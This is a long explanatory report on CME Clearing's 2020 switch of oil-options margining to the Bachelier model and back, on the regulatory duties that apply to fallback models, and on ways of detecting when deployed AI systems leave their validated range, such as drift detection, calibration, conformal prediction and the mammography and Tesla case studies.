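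The four gas options that CME Clearing added on 26 May, two on Dutch and two on British gas, went back with the oil options after fourteen weeks. The August list omits a fuel-oil future, but this has no effect on its own. It also includes only one of the five weekly Brent options. Read literally, the list would have left the other four on the Bachelier model, but CME wrote that all the products it had moved would return, so this was probably a detail of the list.

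### The return on 31 August

CME Clearing announced the return on 13 August, 18 days ahead, after giving only one day's notice of the switch in April. Each product would go back to the model it had used before. CME wrote that it had moved the products to Bachelier "in anticipation of negative strikes or underlying prices". This suggests that it no longer anticipated them, but CME did not state this as its reason and cited no price or volatility behind the decision.

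The decision to switch back makes sense given the oil price. If oil costs $42 and its volatility is 40% a year, the Bachelier model gives a chance of about one in 3.5 million that the price will be negative in three months. With negative prices that unlikely, the main argument for the model no longer applies to short-dated options.

CME could give more notice in August because the delay did no harm. The Bachelier model can value options at $42, whereas Black 76 can't value them at minus $37. A return condition can therefore include a long waiting period, which would be dangerous in a trigger.

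CME Clearing had set no such condition in April, so firms had to decide how much to spend on new software without knowing whether they would need it for a month or for years. Someone who bought an option expiring in December 2022 could not know which model would determine the option's margin for most of its life.

Some software added the Bachelier model only after CME had stopped using it. CQG (2021), a trading software company, announced in February 2021 that the new version of its product included the model, ten months after CME had adopted it and almost six months after CME had dropped it. The announcement quoted the notice that CME had switched back.

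CME could have used its own margin system to set a condition for switching back. With the margin of $10,000 per contract that applied from late April, the most extreme SPAN scenarios move the futures price by $30 a barrel. As long as every contract trades above $30 a barrel, its price stays positive in all sixteen scenarios, and the standard models can value every option with a positive strike.

WTI had been above $30 since the second half of May, so this rule would have allowed a return about three months earlier, provided the margin had not changed. A cautious clearing house would have added a waiting period or a higher price threshold to avoid switching back and forth. The curvature that Baviera and Massaria measured did not fall until mid-July, which supports some delay, but a return in late July would have met both tests.

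Options with negative strikes posed a separate problem, because Black 76 can't value them at any oil price. CME did not explain in its August notice what would happen to any still open on 31 August. There may have been none, since the options that attracted attention in April were on the June contract and had expired long before. A return condition should still cover this case, for example by requiring that all such options have expired or that CME keep valuing them with the fallback.

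### Return, keep or blend?

In 2020 the magazine Energy Risk introduced its podcast *Kaminski and Ronn on negative oil and options pricing* by saying that the market was "gravitating to the Bachelier model". One question for its two guests, both finance professors, was whether the model would last. CME switched its oil options back after a little over four months.

One reason to switch back was that oil traders were used to quoting volatility in percent and comparing current figures with years of percentage data. When a clearing house uses a different measure, every firm has to convert in both directions.

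The stronger reason is that the plain Bachelier model overstates the risk on long-dated options. With oil at $42 and volatility at 40%, it gives an almost 4% chance of a negative price in two years. Some of the options Baviera and Massaria studied had more than two years to run in August 2020.

Switching back was also less disruptive than the original switch. With oil at $10 and volatility at 154%, a firm that had sold 100 three-month puts with a strike equal to the futures price would hedge by selling 35 futures under Black 76 and 50 under the Bachelier model. With oil at $42 and volatility at 40%, it would sell 46 under Black 76 and 50 under Bachelier. So changing models in April would have required the firm to trade 15 futures, and changing back in August only four.

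The main argument for keeping the Bachelier model was that the market would be ready if oil fell towards zero again. Firms had spent the spring adapting their systems, and unused software tends to stop working as other programs change around it. A clearing house that had kept the model would also not need another overnight switch. But keeping it would have distorted long-dated option values in every normal year.

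A blend such as the displaced model would have reduced both problems, but someone would have had to choose the price floor. None of the three studies of 2020 tests a displaced model against that year's option prices. CME would also have been replacing two models that firms knew with one that most had never used for oil.

On this evidence, CME's decision to switch back was reasonable, but it did not prepare well enough for the next time. It could have kept the Bachelier model running in the background and published its margin figures alongside the official ones, at least during the 18 days before the return. Firms would then have seen the effect on their own accounts in advance. Choi and colleagues mention parallel use among the purposes of their review, but CME did not offer it in its notice.

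### CME's arrangements since then

CME still has the tools to switch again, as CME Group lists the Bachelier model among those its SPAN software supports. But it doesn't appear to have published a standing plan that firms could use to find the price at which it would change models. CME Clearing wrote the April 2020 plan only for the months ahead, and in August it neither renewed nor withdrew the thresholds.

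The choice between dollar moves and percentage moves has come up again in SPAN 2, the newer margin system. Part of that system estimates possible losses from past price changes, and a volatility floor keeps the estimate from falling too low after a calm period. In May 2026, CME Group (2026) announced that it would change this floor for crude oil from a normal basis (dollar moves) to a lognormal basis (percentage moves). The change applies to the margin calculation, not to the model that values options.

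CME's stated aim was "more consistent notional coverage levels", meaning margin should cover a steadier share of a contract's value. A floor of $2 a day, for example, is 4% of the price when oil costs $50 but only 2% when it costs $100, roughly the price in April 2026. A percentage floor fixes this at high prices, but in another crash it would shrink with the oil price, as the margin on India's MCX did in 2020. Other parts of SPAN 2 would then have to keep margin from falling too low.

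## What did regulators do, and what do financial rules require when a model fails?

CME had no clear obligation to publish a plan for replacing its options model, in April 2020 or afterward. The CFTC knew that CME was preparing for negative prices, and after the crash it told the rest of the industry to prepare too, but it does not appear to have published any assessment of the switch. The CFTC's margin rules, like the guidance that US bank regulators rewrote in 2026, mostly concern keeping the standard model sound.

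### The CFTC before and after the crash

CME told CFTC staff about its preparations on or about 1 April. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert Regarding the CFTC’s Further Response*, Tarbert (2020) told a meeting on 28 May that the crash had not surprised the CFTC, which had been in regular contact with exchanges for weeks in anticipation of negative prices. He did not mention the options model, so it is unclear whether anyone at the agency had looked at CME's thresholds before CME published them.

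On 13 May, 23 days after the crash and six days before the June contract expired, three CFTC divisions issued the *Staff Advisory on Risk Management and Market Integrity under Current Market Conditions* (2020), known as letter 20-17. They told exchanges, brokers and clearing houses to prepare for extreme volatility, thin trading and possibly negative prices. The advisory created no new duties. The divisions called it a precaution and wrote that it implied nothing about whether any firm had followed the rules.

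Staff gave exchanges the longest list of reminders. For a contract that ends in physical delivery, an exchange must monitor whether the futures price converges with the commodity's price, and try in good faith to resolve threats to supplies or the delivery process. The delivery process was the relevant part in April 2020, because oil was plentiful and buyers feared having nowhere to put it. For contracts that pay out in cash, the exchange must keep checking that the outside price it relies on is still suitable. Staff also reminded exchanges that they must have trading pauses, restrict speculative positions where necessary, and keep emergency powers, such as closing out positions or demanding special margin.

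Brokers that belong to a clearing house must stress-test their own positions and any large customer accounts at least once a week. They must also check every week that they could pay their margin calls in cash, and every quarter that they could sell off the positions they carry. Staff suggested reminding customers that they can lose more than they deposit, and making sure customers understand how a contract settles at a negative price. The suggestion came too late for Interactive Brokers' customers, although US brokers already had to warn new customers in writing that they could lose more than their deposit.

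In the two paragraphs for clearing houses, staff repeated the rules on margin and back-testing and told clearing houses to prepare for negative prices. They did not say which options model to use when prices are near zero, when to switch models or when to switch back, although CME was using the Bachelier model at the time. They also did not ask firms to report whether their systems were ready.

### The interim report

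CFTC staff published their interim report on 23 November 2020, seven months after the crash. It covers the oil market, storage, open positions, orders and trading pauses between 1 January and 21 April. Staff said they had not identified the root cause of any price movement or judged whether any trader behaved properly. The report leaves out the WTI contract on ICE and gives the views of staff, not the Commission's.

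The report deals with the change of options model in a footnote, which explains why the Bachelier model can handle negative prices. The report summarises CME's plan of 8 April as a promise of one day's notice and leaves out its price thresholds. It was unlikely to evaluate the switch, because the period it covers ends the day before CME first used the new model in a margin run, and because staff from the CFTC's market oversight and economics offices wrote it, not the division that supervises clearing houses.

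Officials gave several reasons for reporting only facts. Tarbert said in a press release from the CFTC (2020) that the agency could not provide a more definitive analysis at that time, just as it could not confirm or deny reports of investigations. The law also limits what staff can publish about individual traders. Scott Mixon, the acting chief economist, told reporters there was no "super-simple story" of what people had been doing in the market that day, according to Goodman (2020), in *The U.S. Futures Watchdog Won’t Assign Blame for the Oil Price Crash*.

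For these reasons, staff avoided blaming particular traders. They could still have reviewed CME's switching plan, because the thresholds and the settlement prices were public.

### Critics inside and outside the agency

One of the CFTC's five commissioners attacked the report on the day it came out. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, called it "incomplete and inadequate" and made five main criticisms:

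1. Staff listed factors that "coincided with" the price fall, but did not establish that any of them caused it.
2. They did not analyse why the futures price came apart from the price of physical oil on 20 April. Many companies use that day's settlement price in their own contracts, so the gap could have harmed them.
3. They relied on anecdotes about storage. Cushing held about 60 million barrels, 16 million below its working capacity, and had generally held more than 60 million between December 2015 and June 2017 without trouble for the contract.
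4. They counted the unusual number of trading-at-settlement orders but did not examine how these affected the price. The CFTC had already brought two cases over the use of such orders to manipulate futures prices.
5. They did not explain the last twenty minutes of trading. Supply and demand were much the same on 20 and 21 April, yet the contract settled far below zero on one day and above it on the next.

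The fifth criticism is the most convincing, because a storage shortage that lasts for weeks can't by itself explain a price that recovers overnight. The third is weaker, because empty tanks are no use to a buyer if someone else has already rented them, and Berkovitz gave no figures for rented space. On the second, staff do record that two price indices for other US crudes also went negative on 20 April, but these indices follow WTI closely, so they are poor evidence that physical oil had become worthless.

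None of these criticisms concerns the options model. Commissioner Rostin Behnam came closer to asking whether CME's prepared controls had worked. In *Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Staff Report*, Behnam (2020) commended the staff and described the crash as the best available test of the automatic trading pauses. The CFTC was about to consider new principles for such controls, and Behnam argued that it should consider requiring something more specific from every exchange if the pauses had worked, and stronger controls if they had not.

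Behnam also objected that the CFTC had adopted a position limits rule in October without properly addressing at least eight public comments about 20 April. The same kind of test would have suited CME's switching plan, but neither commissioner proposed one.

The campaign group Better Markets complained in its *CFTC Staff Report on WTI Negative Pricing and Trading Irregularities* (2020) that the CFTC staff's report lacked clear objectives and objectivity. Neal Wolkoff, a former chief operating officer of NYMEX, told Goodman that the CFTC could have suggested improvements, such as a second delivery point and better reporting of free storage at Cushing, without blaming anyone.

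No final report appears to have followed. Dorothy DeWitt, the CFTC's head of market oversight, had told reporters that calling the report "interim" did not mean there would or would not be another. A year after the crash, the CFTC declined to say whether it was still working on a final report, according to Argus Media's *Final word on April 2020 negative oil price unspoken* (2021). CME had little reason to publish a critical review of its own, since its chief executive had said within days of the crash that the market "worked to perfection".

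### What a clearing house must check

In the current eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, CFTC regulation 39.13 sets the basic standard for margin. A clearing house must collect enough initial margin to cover price moves between its last collection of payments from a member and the point when it could close that member's positions after a default. The margin must be sufficient at least 99% of the time, measured on past data. The clearing house chooses a suitable period of data for each product, taking the product's volatility patterns into account.

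Clearing houses must review every day whether their margin is adequate. Their main tool is the back-test, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines as a comparison of margin requirements with historical price changes. They must run one daily for products in a volatile market. The 2019 text of the rule, reproduced by LegalFix, requires back-tests to use at least the previous 30 days of data.

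Thirty days is a short period for testing margin. Suppose a clearing house's margin covers losses on only 97% of days, so it falls short three times as often as the rule allows. If each day is independent, there is still a 40% chance of seeing no shortfall in 30 days.

A longer back-test period would not have solved the problem in April 2020, because back-tests can only use past price changes and WTI futures had never traded below zero before Monday 20 April. The old options models could have passed every back-test up to the previous Friday, even though they could not represent negative prices.

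Some clearing houses automatically raise the margin on an account after three back-test shortfalls in a year. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Understanding Margin Model Performance* warns that this can amplify margin increases in a crisis. The federation represents exchanges and clearing houses, so it has an interest in flexible rules, but the concern is reasonable because a trigger based on recent losses tends to require more cash when cash is scarce.

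Regulation 39.36 adds checks for systemically important clearing houses such as CME's. They must analyse the sensitivity of their margin model at least monthly, according to the eCFR. They must also assess the model's theoretical and empirical properties at least once a year, or sooner if there are material market developments, according to FindLaw.

The theoretical assessment is the check most likely to expose an assumption that prices stay above zero, because it does not depend on past prices. The fall in oil prices in March 2020 was probably a material development. CME does not appear to have published an assessment from that time, so it is unclear whether its 8 April plan resulted from one.

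An independent party must also validate the margin systems. A validator had presumably examined the Bachelier model for spread options, but that review would not have shown whether the model suited options on the oil price itself or whether $8 was a sensible threshold for switching.

### The nearest thing to a required fallback

The 2019 text of regulation 39.13 requires a clearing house to have "written procedures and sound valuation models" for times when price data are unavailable or unreliable. This requirement arguably applied in April 2020, even though futures prices were available and the fault was in the options model. CME had no current prices for options that did not trade, and the standard models were not a sound way to value the low-strike puts among them.

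On this second reading, which seems the better one, CME had to have something like the Bachelier model ready. But the rule does not require a clearing house to publish a trigger for switching models, notify members or set a condition for switching back. Neglect alone does not explain these gaps, since the CFTC had published a long set of amendments to its clearing-house rules, *Derivatives Clearing Organization General Provisions and Core Principles* (2020), on 27 January, twelve weeks before the crash.

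The international principles for financial market infrastructures, which the bodies now known as CPMI and IOSCO published in 2012, also require 99% coverage and sound valuation models for times when price data are poor. (CPMI is a committee of central banks, and IOSCO brings together securities regulators.) In January 2025, the two bodies and the Basel Committee completed further work on margin, which aims to help firms predict margin calls. For example, clearing houses should offer tools that let members estimate their margin under hypothetical conditions. In April 2020, such a tool could have shown members how much margin they would owe under the Bachelier model, if CME had included that model in the tool.

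### How quickly can a clearing house change its model?

Two CFTC procedures could apply to a change of model at a systemically important clearing house.

| Procedure | Normal notice to the CFTC | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule change, under regulation 40.6 | At least 10 business days | No later than 24 hours after the change |
| Change that could materially affect the clearing house's risks, under regulation 40.10 | At least 60 days | No later than 24 hours after the change |

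In letter 20-17, CFTC staff reminded exchanges that they should file an emergency rule before using it, and should file afterward only if filing first is impracticable.

The public record does not show which procedure CME used to switch to the Bachelier model, or whether it filed anything. The footnote in the staff report mentions CME's plan but no filing. CME may have considered the choice of options model a technical matter that its existing rules covered.

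CME first told the CFTC about its preparations roughly three weeks before the switch, so if the 60-day procedure applied, it did not have time to give the normal notice. It would have needed the agency's early agreement or the emergency exception, either of which would have been easy to justify after 20 April.

If CME filed the plan in advance, CFTC staff had a chance to ask why the threshold was $8 and how the switch would end. If CME relied on emergency powers, it may have been using the new model before any regulator reviewed the details. A regulator could avoid such a late review by approving the whole procedure beforehand, so that the clearing house only has to report that a trigger has been met.

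### Guidance for banks

Banks use many of the same options models but answer to different supervisors. From 2011, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that other bank regulators adopted. Regulators expected banks to validate models independently, understand their limits, and track overrides, which are cases where staff ignore or change a model's output. The regulators treated frequent overrides as a sign that the model needed revision.

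The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew older documents on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

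Several parts of the guidance would be relevant to a bank that had to change models overnight:

- **New uses.** A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider analysing the new use and reviewing its controls. CME's switch was an extension of this kind.
- **Urgent uses.** Validation normally comes first, but a bank may use a model earlier if it has an urgent need. It should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.
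- **Shared assumptions.** A bank should consider whether several models could fail together because they rely on the same assumption. Black 76 and the Whaley model are an example, and neither could have served as a fallback for the other.
- **Poor performance.** If a model stops working as expected, a bank may adjust its output (an "overlay"), recalibrate it or rebuild it. The agencies do not mention switching to a second model prepared in advance.

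The agencies' definition of a model excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A rule to switch models when oil settles below $8 could therefore fall outside the guidance, even though the guidance would cover both models. Yet the thresholds were the weakest part of CME's plan, because the price passed through them in one afternoon.

A bank may also give an unused fallback little attention. If no important decision depends on a model, the bank can treat it as immaterial and do little more than keep it on a list and monitor it. The agencies do advise monitoring the conditions that could make such a model important. For a fallback, those conditions include the event that triggers its use, so a careful bank would test the model beforehand.

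The consultancy CRA says in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that international approaches to model risk are moving further apart. The Bank of England's 2023 guidance, SS1/23, addresses the response to model failure more explicitly and prominently than the US guidance does. One of its five principles covers what banks should do when a model underperforms, including adjusting its output, restricting its use and escalating the problem to senior staff. The guidance does not require banks to have a second model.

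### Generative and agentic AI in banks

The 2026 US guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank must choose suitable controls for these systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that they still fall under the general expectations for managing risk, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

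On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examining how banks use AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The document follows the US administration in using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Examiners are to consider what could happen if a system fails rather than how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents (OCC, 2026).

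The framework includes several elements of a switching procedure. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record in advance when a system needs human review or suspension. For systems with serious consequences or a lot of autonomy, it may also document and test how it would contain a failure, suspend the system, keep the business running and recover. These plans can include fallback processes.

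This is closer to CME's plan than anything in the 2026 model guidance, and it adds a test of the fallback. But all of it is optional. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets neither enforceable standards nor new expectations for banks, although it indicates what examiners may ask about.

### Which duties reach the fallback?

Most of these duties apply to whichever model is in use. They reach the fallback fully only after the switch.

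| Rule or guidance | Standard model | Fallback before the switch | Trigger and return condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC margin coverage and back-tests | Required | Not required | Not covered |
| CFTC rule on valuation models when price data are poor | Required | Probably required | Not covered |
| 2026 US bank guidance | Recommended checks | Recommended, but light if the bank considers it immaterial | Probably not covered |
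| OCC framework for AI | Suggested controls | Suggested testing for high-risk uses | Suggested conditions for suspension |

When CME adopted the Bachelier model, the 99% standard and the daily back-tests applied to it immediately, without a rule change. A clearing house therefore can't use a fallback to escape its margin requirements. The rules are weaker before the switch, because no US rule clearly requires anyone to show that the trigger leaves enough time or that other firms can process the new model's results.

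General duties partly cover model failures, but regulators have tended to enforce them after the damage is done. The penalties for Interactive Brokers and the LME were based on such duties, not on a specific rule about fallbacks. India's SEBI is an exception, because its 2020 rule sets out in advance the fallback, its trigger and the return to the normal procedure.

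## How can anyone tell that a deployed AI system has left its validated range?

CME could watch one public number, the settlement price, and it knew the point at which its formula stopped working. AI systems rarely have a single number to watch or a known threshold. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, for example, contains three million numbers, and none of them alone shows whether the photograph is within the system's validated range. An AI system also doesn't usually crash on unfamiliar inputs, and its wrong answers tend to look like its right ones. This is closer to Black 76's silent failure at low prices than to its visible failure below zero.

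### Operational design domain

Engineers specify the conditions a self-driving car is meant for, called its operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition that covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. A car might be limited to motorways in one region, in daylight. This domain becomes a validated range only once someone has tested the car across it. Nobody can list every possible driving situation, so the tests have to cover the essential ones.

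It is much easier to tell when a system has left its validated range if its task is narrow. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, describes a model that detects weld defects in photographs. Experts limited the image brightness and allowed the camera angle to vary by 30 degrees either way and the piece to be up to 5 millimetres out of position. Ordinary software can check these limits before the model receives the photograph. But a photograph can pass every check and still show a type of steel that the tests didn't cover.

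### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The inputs may be unfamiliar, or the right answer to a familiar input may have changed.

Suppose a model answers questions about income tax, and its developers tested it on questions from employees. If farmers start using it, they will ask unfamiliar questions, which changes the distribution of the inputs, X. If parliament changes the tax rate in January, employees will keep asking the same questions but the old answers will be wrong, which changes the distribution of the right answers, Y, given X. A detector that examines only the inputs can pick up the farmers' unfamiliar questions but not the new tax rate.

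Both changes can happen at once. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives the example of hospital models trained on diagnosis codes from before the coronavirus pandemic. From 2020, the mix of codes and the relationships between them were different, and the mix had changed partly because new codes had come into use. The models performed worse as a result.

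### Confidence scores

The easiest way to detect that a system has left its validated range is to use its own confidence. The operator scores each answer, either from the model's internal probabilities or by asking the model how sure it is, and sends low-scoring answers for checking.

For this to work, the confidence scores need to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. They also need to discriminate, meaning right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A model that is right on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out the errors.

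*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured both properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, using tools to complete multi-step tasks. The benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench, with 26 airline customer-service tasks. After each task, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence.

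Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An operator who looked only at calibration could therefore wrongly conclude that confidence scores had become a reliable warning on open-ended tasks too.

Twenty-six tasks is a small sample. The researchers started with 50 but dropped 24 because earlier work had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Removing the faulty tasks improved calibration, because a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. A live system can also look overconfident when the people who check its answers make mistakes.

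### Distance from the training data

Another detector ignores the answer and asks whether the input resembles anything the developers used:

1. A model converts each training input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar texts or images lie close together.
2. The operator measures how far ordinary inputs usually are from their nearest neighbours in the training data.
3. The operator sets a limit that, for example, only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed.
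4. Software flags any new input beyond the limit.

An input's distance from the validated inputs doesn't reliably indicate its risk. A simple question in an unusual dialect can be far from them and still be easy to answer. A request to refund $50,000 can be dangerous even if it is close to a validated request to refund $50. The two differ by a few characters, and their embeddings may be almost the same.

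Distance works better for comparing whole groups of inputs. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a public collection of a million real requests sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They grouped the English requests by date, type of user and location, and built 192 pairs in which the training data came from one group and the test requests from another. They measured the difference between two groups by comparing 1,000 requests from each. On their main scale, where 1 means practically identical and 0 means completely different, requests from different periods scored 0.54 on average and requests from different places scored 0.05.

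They also fine-tuned small open models on each group and compared each model's answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on data that matched the test requests. The mismatched models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the difference was in the type of user. A losing answer may still have been acceptable, so these figures don't measure a drop in accuracy. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the comparisons. The result matters most for small specialised models, such as one that a company trains on last year's customer messages. Larger general-purpose models have seen much more varied data and may be less affected.

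Group comparisons show that the users have changed, but not which individual request the model will get wrong. They also need enough data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three methods on chest X-rays from when COVID-19 appeared, and found that detection depended heavily on sample size and patient characteristics.

### Disagreement among models

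An operator can also give the same input to several models and treat disagreement as a warning. This method suits commercial products because it doesn't require access to their inner workings. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used it to monitor software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. They tested it on 2,919 scans, using the amount of agreement to sort the software's results into levels of confidence for radiologists, each with its own suggested action. They note that hospitals commonly don't monitor such products after installing them.

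Agreement between models can mislead because models can share a mistake. If two models each miss 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same case only once in 400. But two models that learned from similar scans may miss nearly the same 5%, so their agreement would be false reassurance. Black 76 and the Whaley model both assume that prices can't fall below zero, so they would have agreed misleadingly on low-strike puts in April 2020.

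A version that takes less compute is to ask one model the same question several times. This catches answers that vary between attempts, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers something the other methods lack, a mathematical guarantee. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers, or a range, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a grid operator wants a range for tomorrow's electricity demand that is right at least 90% of the time:

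1. It takes 99 past days that its forecasting model was not trained on.
2. For each day, it calculates how far the forecast was from actual demand.
3. It sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, which in this example is 40 megawatts.
4. It reports tomorrow's forecast plus or minus 40 megawatts.

With n past cases and an accepted failure rate of α, the limit is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where C(X) is the reported range for input X. It holds for any forecasting model, though a bad model's ranges will be wide.

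The proof requires only that the new day be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that any order of the 100 days would have been equally likely. The new day's error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

Distribution shift violates this condition. If a heat wave doubles the typical error and the errors follow a bell curve, the range of plus or minus 40 megawatts contains the true demand only about 59% of the time. The range looks the same as before, so the output doesn't show that the guarantee no longer holds.

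The operator can adjust to new conditions by giving more weight to past days that resemble them, but only if it knows how the inputs have changed and has enough similar days. Or it can widen the range after each miss, but only if it learns the right answer soon afterwards.

Even without a lasting shift, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. If one case in a thousand is unusual and the range is wrong in every such case, overall coverage falls only from 90% to 89.91%, so a report on average coverage would not reveal the problem.

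### Outcomes arrive late

The most direct check compares the system's answers with actual outcomes. It can catch both unfamiliar inputs and changes in the correct answers, but the outcomes may not be known for years.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first evaluated Google's mammography system on almost 116,000 women, most of them screened in 2016. They needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which of these women had cancer, because women in the UK programme attend every three years. Between November 2023 and February 2024, they ran the system at twelve London sites without letting it affect anyone's care.

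They had used the older data to set the score at which the system flags a woman for further tests, with a separate score for each of the two screening services. After about two weeks, they found that the system was flagging far too many women.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Human first reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
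| Human first reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The team had no cancer outcomes yet, so it tracked the share of women flagged, or recall rate. It had decided that the AI's rate should not exceed the human reader's by more than two percentage points. This is the closest parallel to CME's rule in the medical evidence, because it uses one number that is easy to track and a limit set beforehand. Among 200 women at service 1, the original threshold would flag about 23, compared with about 12 at the limit. Only one or two of those 200 women would have cancer, far too few to judge accuracy.

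But a system that flagged the right number of women but the wrong ones would pass this test. The human comparison had also changed, because readers had become better at clearing healthy women since 2016. Even after the correction, service 2 stayed more than five points above the human reader.

The system could still rank mammograms by risk about as well as before, so the problem was mainly the threshold. Newer X-ray machines were one source of the shift. In the older data, the system had already flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, which examined a different screening programme, found that a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Software can check the type of machine exactly, so a hospital could have included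 it in the validated range from the start.

The mistake harmed no one because nobody acted on the AI's results. If the system had been in use as a reader, doctors would have had more work during the two weeks before the review, and healthy women might have had unnecessary tests.

Operators can shorten the wait by paying people to check a sample of answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that needs only a small number of human checks because it combines them with a second model's predictions. In one experiment, the researchers monitored a small medical language model while gradually mixing in questions from another field. In their image tests, the method did better than the alternatives they tested.

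An operator deciding whether a system has left its validated range has to choose between speed and certainty. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this decision as change-point detection, an older statistical problem in which a rule decides after each observation whether to raise an alarm. A more sensitive rule reacts sooner but raises more false alarms. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% and the operator checks 100 answers a day, the rise takes four or five days to stand out clearly from chance.

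*AEGIS*, a framework for supervising medical AI after approval, sets limits on both inputs and performance. In a test on public data for a model that predicts sepsis, the framework raised an alarm when a drift score exceeded 0.90 and rejected any version of the model that detected fewer than 65% of cases in a fixed set of 4,067 patients. Testing on a fixed set can show that an update has damaged the model, but the drift score is needed to detect changes in the current patients.

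### A warning just before the crash

Detecting a problem within two weeks is fast for a hospital but much too slow for a car. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone, and a separate function is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether the software detects poor visibility in time.

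NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne particles, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

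The car relied on the same cameras to drive and to detect when they were no longer adequate for driving. The safeguards at Interactive Brokers had a similar weakness in April 2020. A detector with its own source of information, such as a radar unit or a local weather report, is less likely to fail at the same time as the system it monitors.

Tesla was also slow to respond. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

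These concerns are not a finding that the software is defective. NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024, upgraded it in March 2026, and was still asking Tesla for information on 2 July, according to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

### A million requests

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a system's million requests (0.1%) fall outside its validated range. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary requests would raise 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

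The detector catches 950 of the 1,000 out-of-range requests and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary requests, so fewer than 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct.

The detector's quality is the same in every row of the next table. Only the share of unusual requests changes.

| Share out of range | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
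| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Whether an automatic switch is practical depends largely on how much each alarm changes. If an alarm diverts only the request that caused it, the operator handles about 1.1% of requests in a slower way, most of them unnecessarily. That may be acceptable, but if a person needs two minutes for each, the 10,940 alarms take about 365 hours.

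Moving the whole system to its fallback after a single alarm is unworkable. If about 1% of a million daily requests set off an alarm, there would be one roughly every eight seconds, and the system would hardly ever run in its normal mode. CME could let one settlement price of one contract change the model for all its oil options because a false reading of that price was very unlikely.

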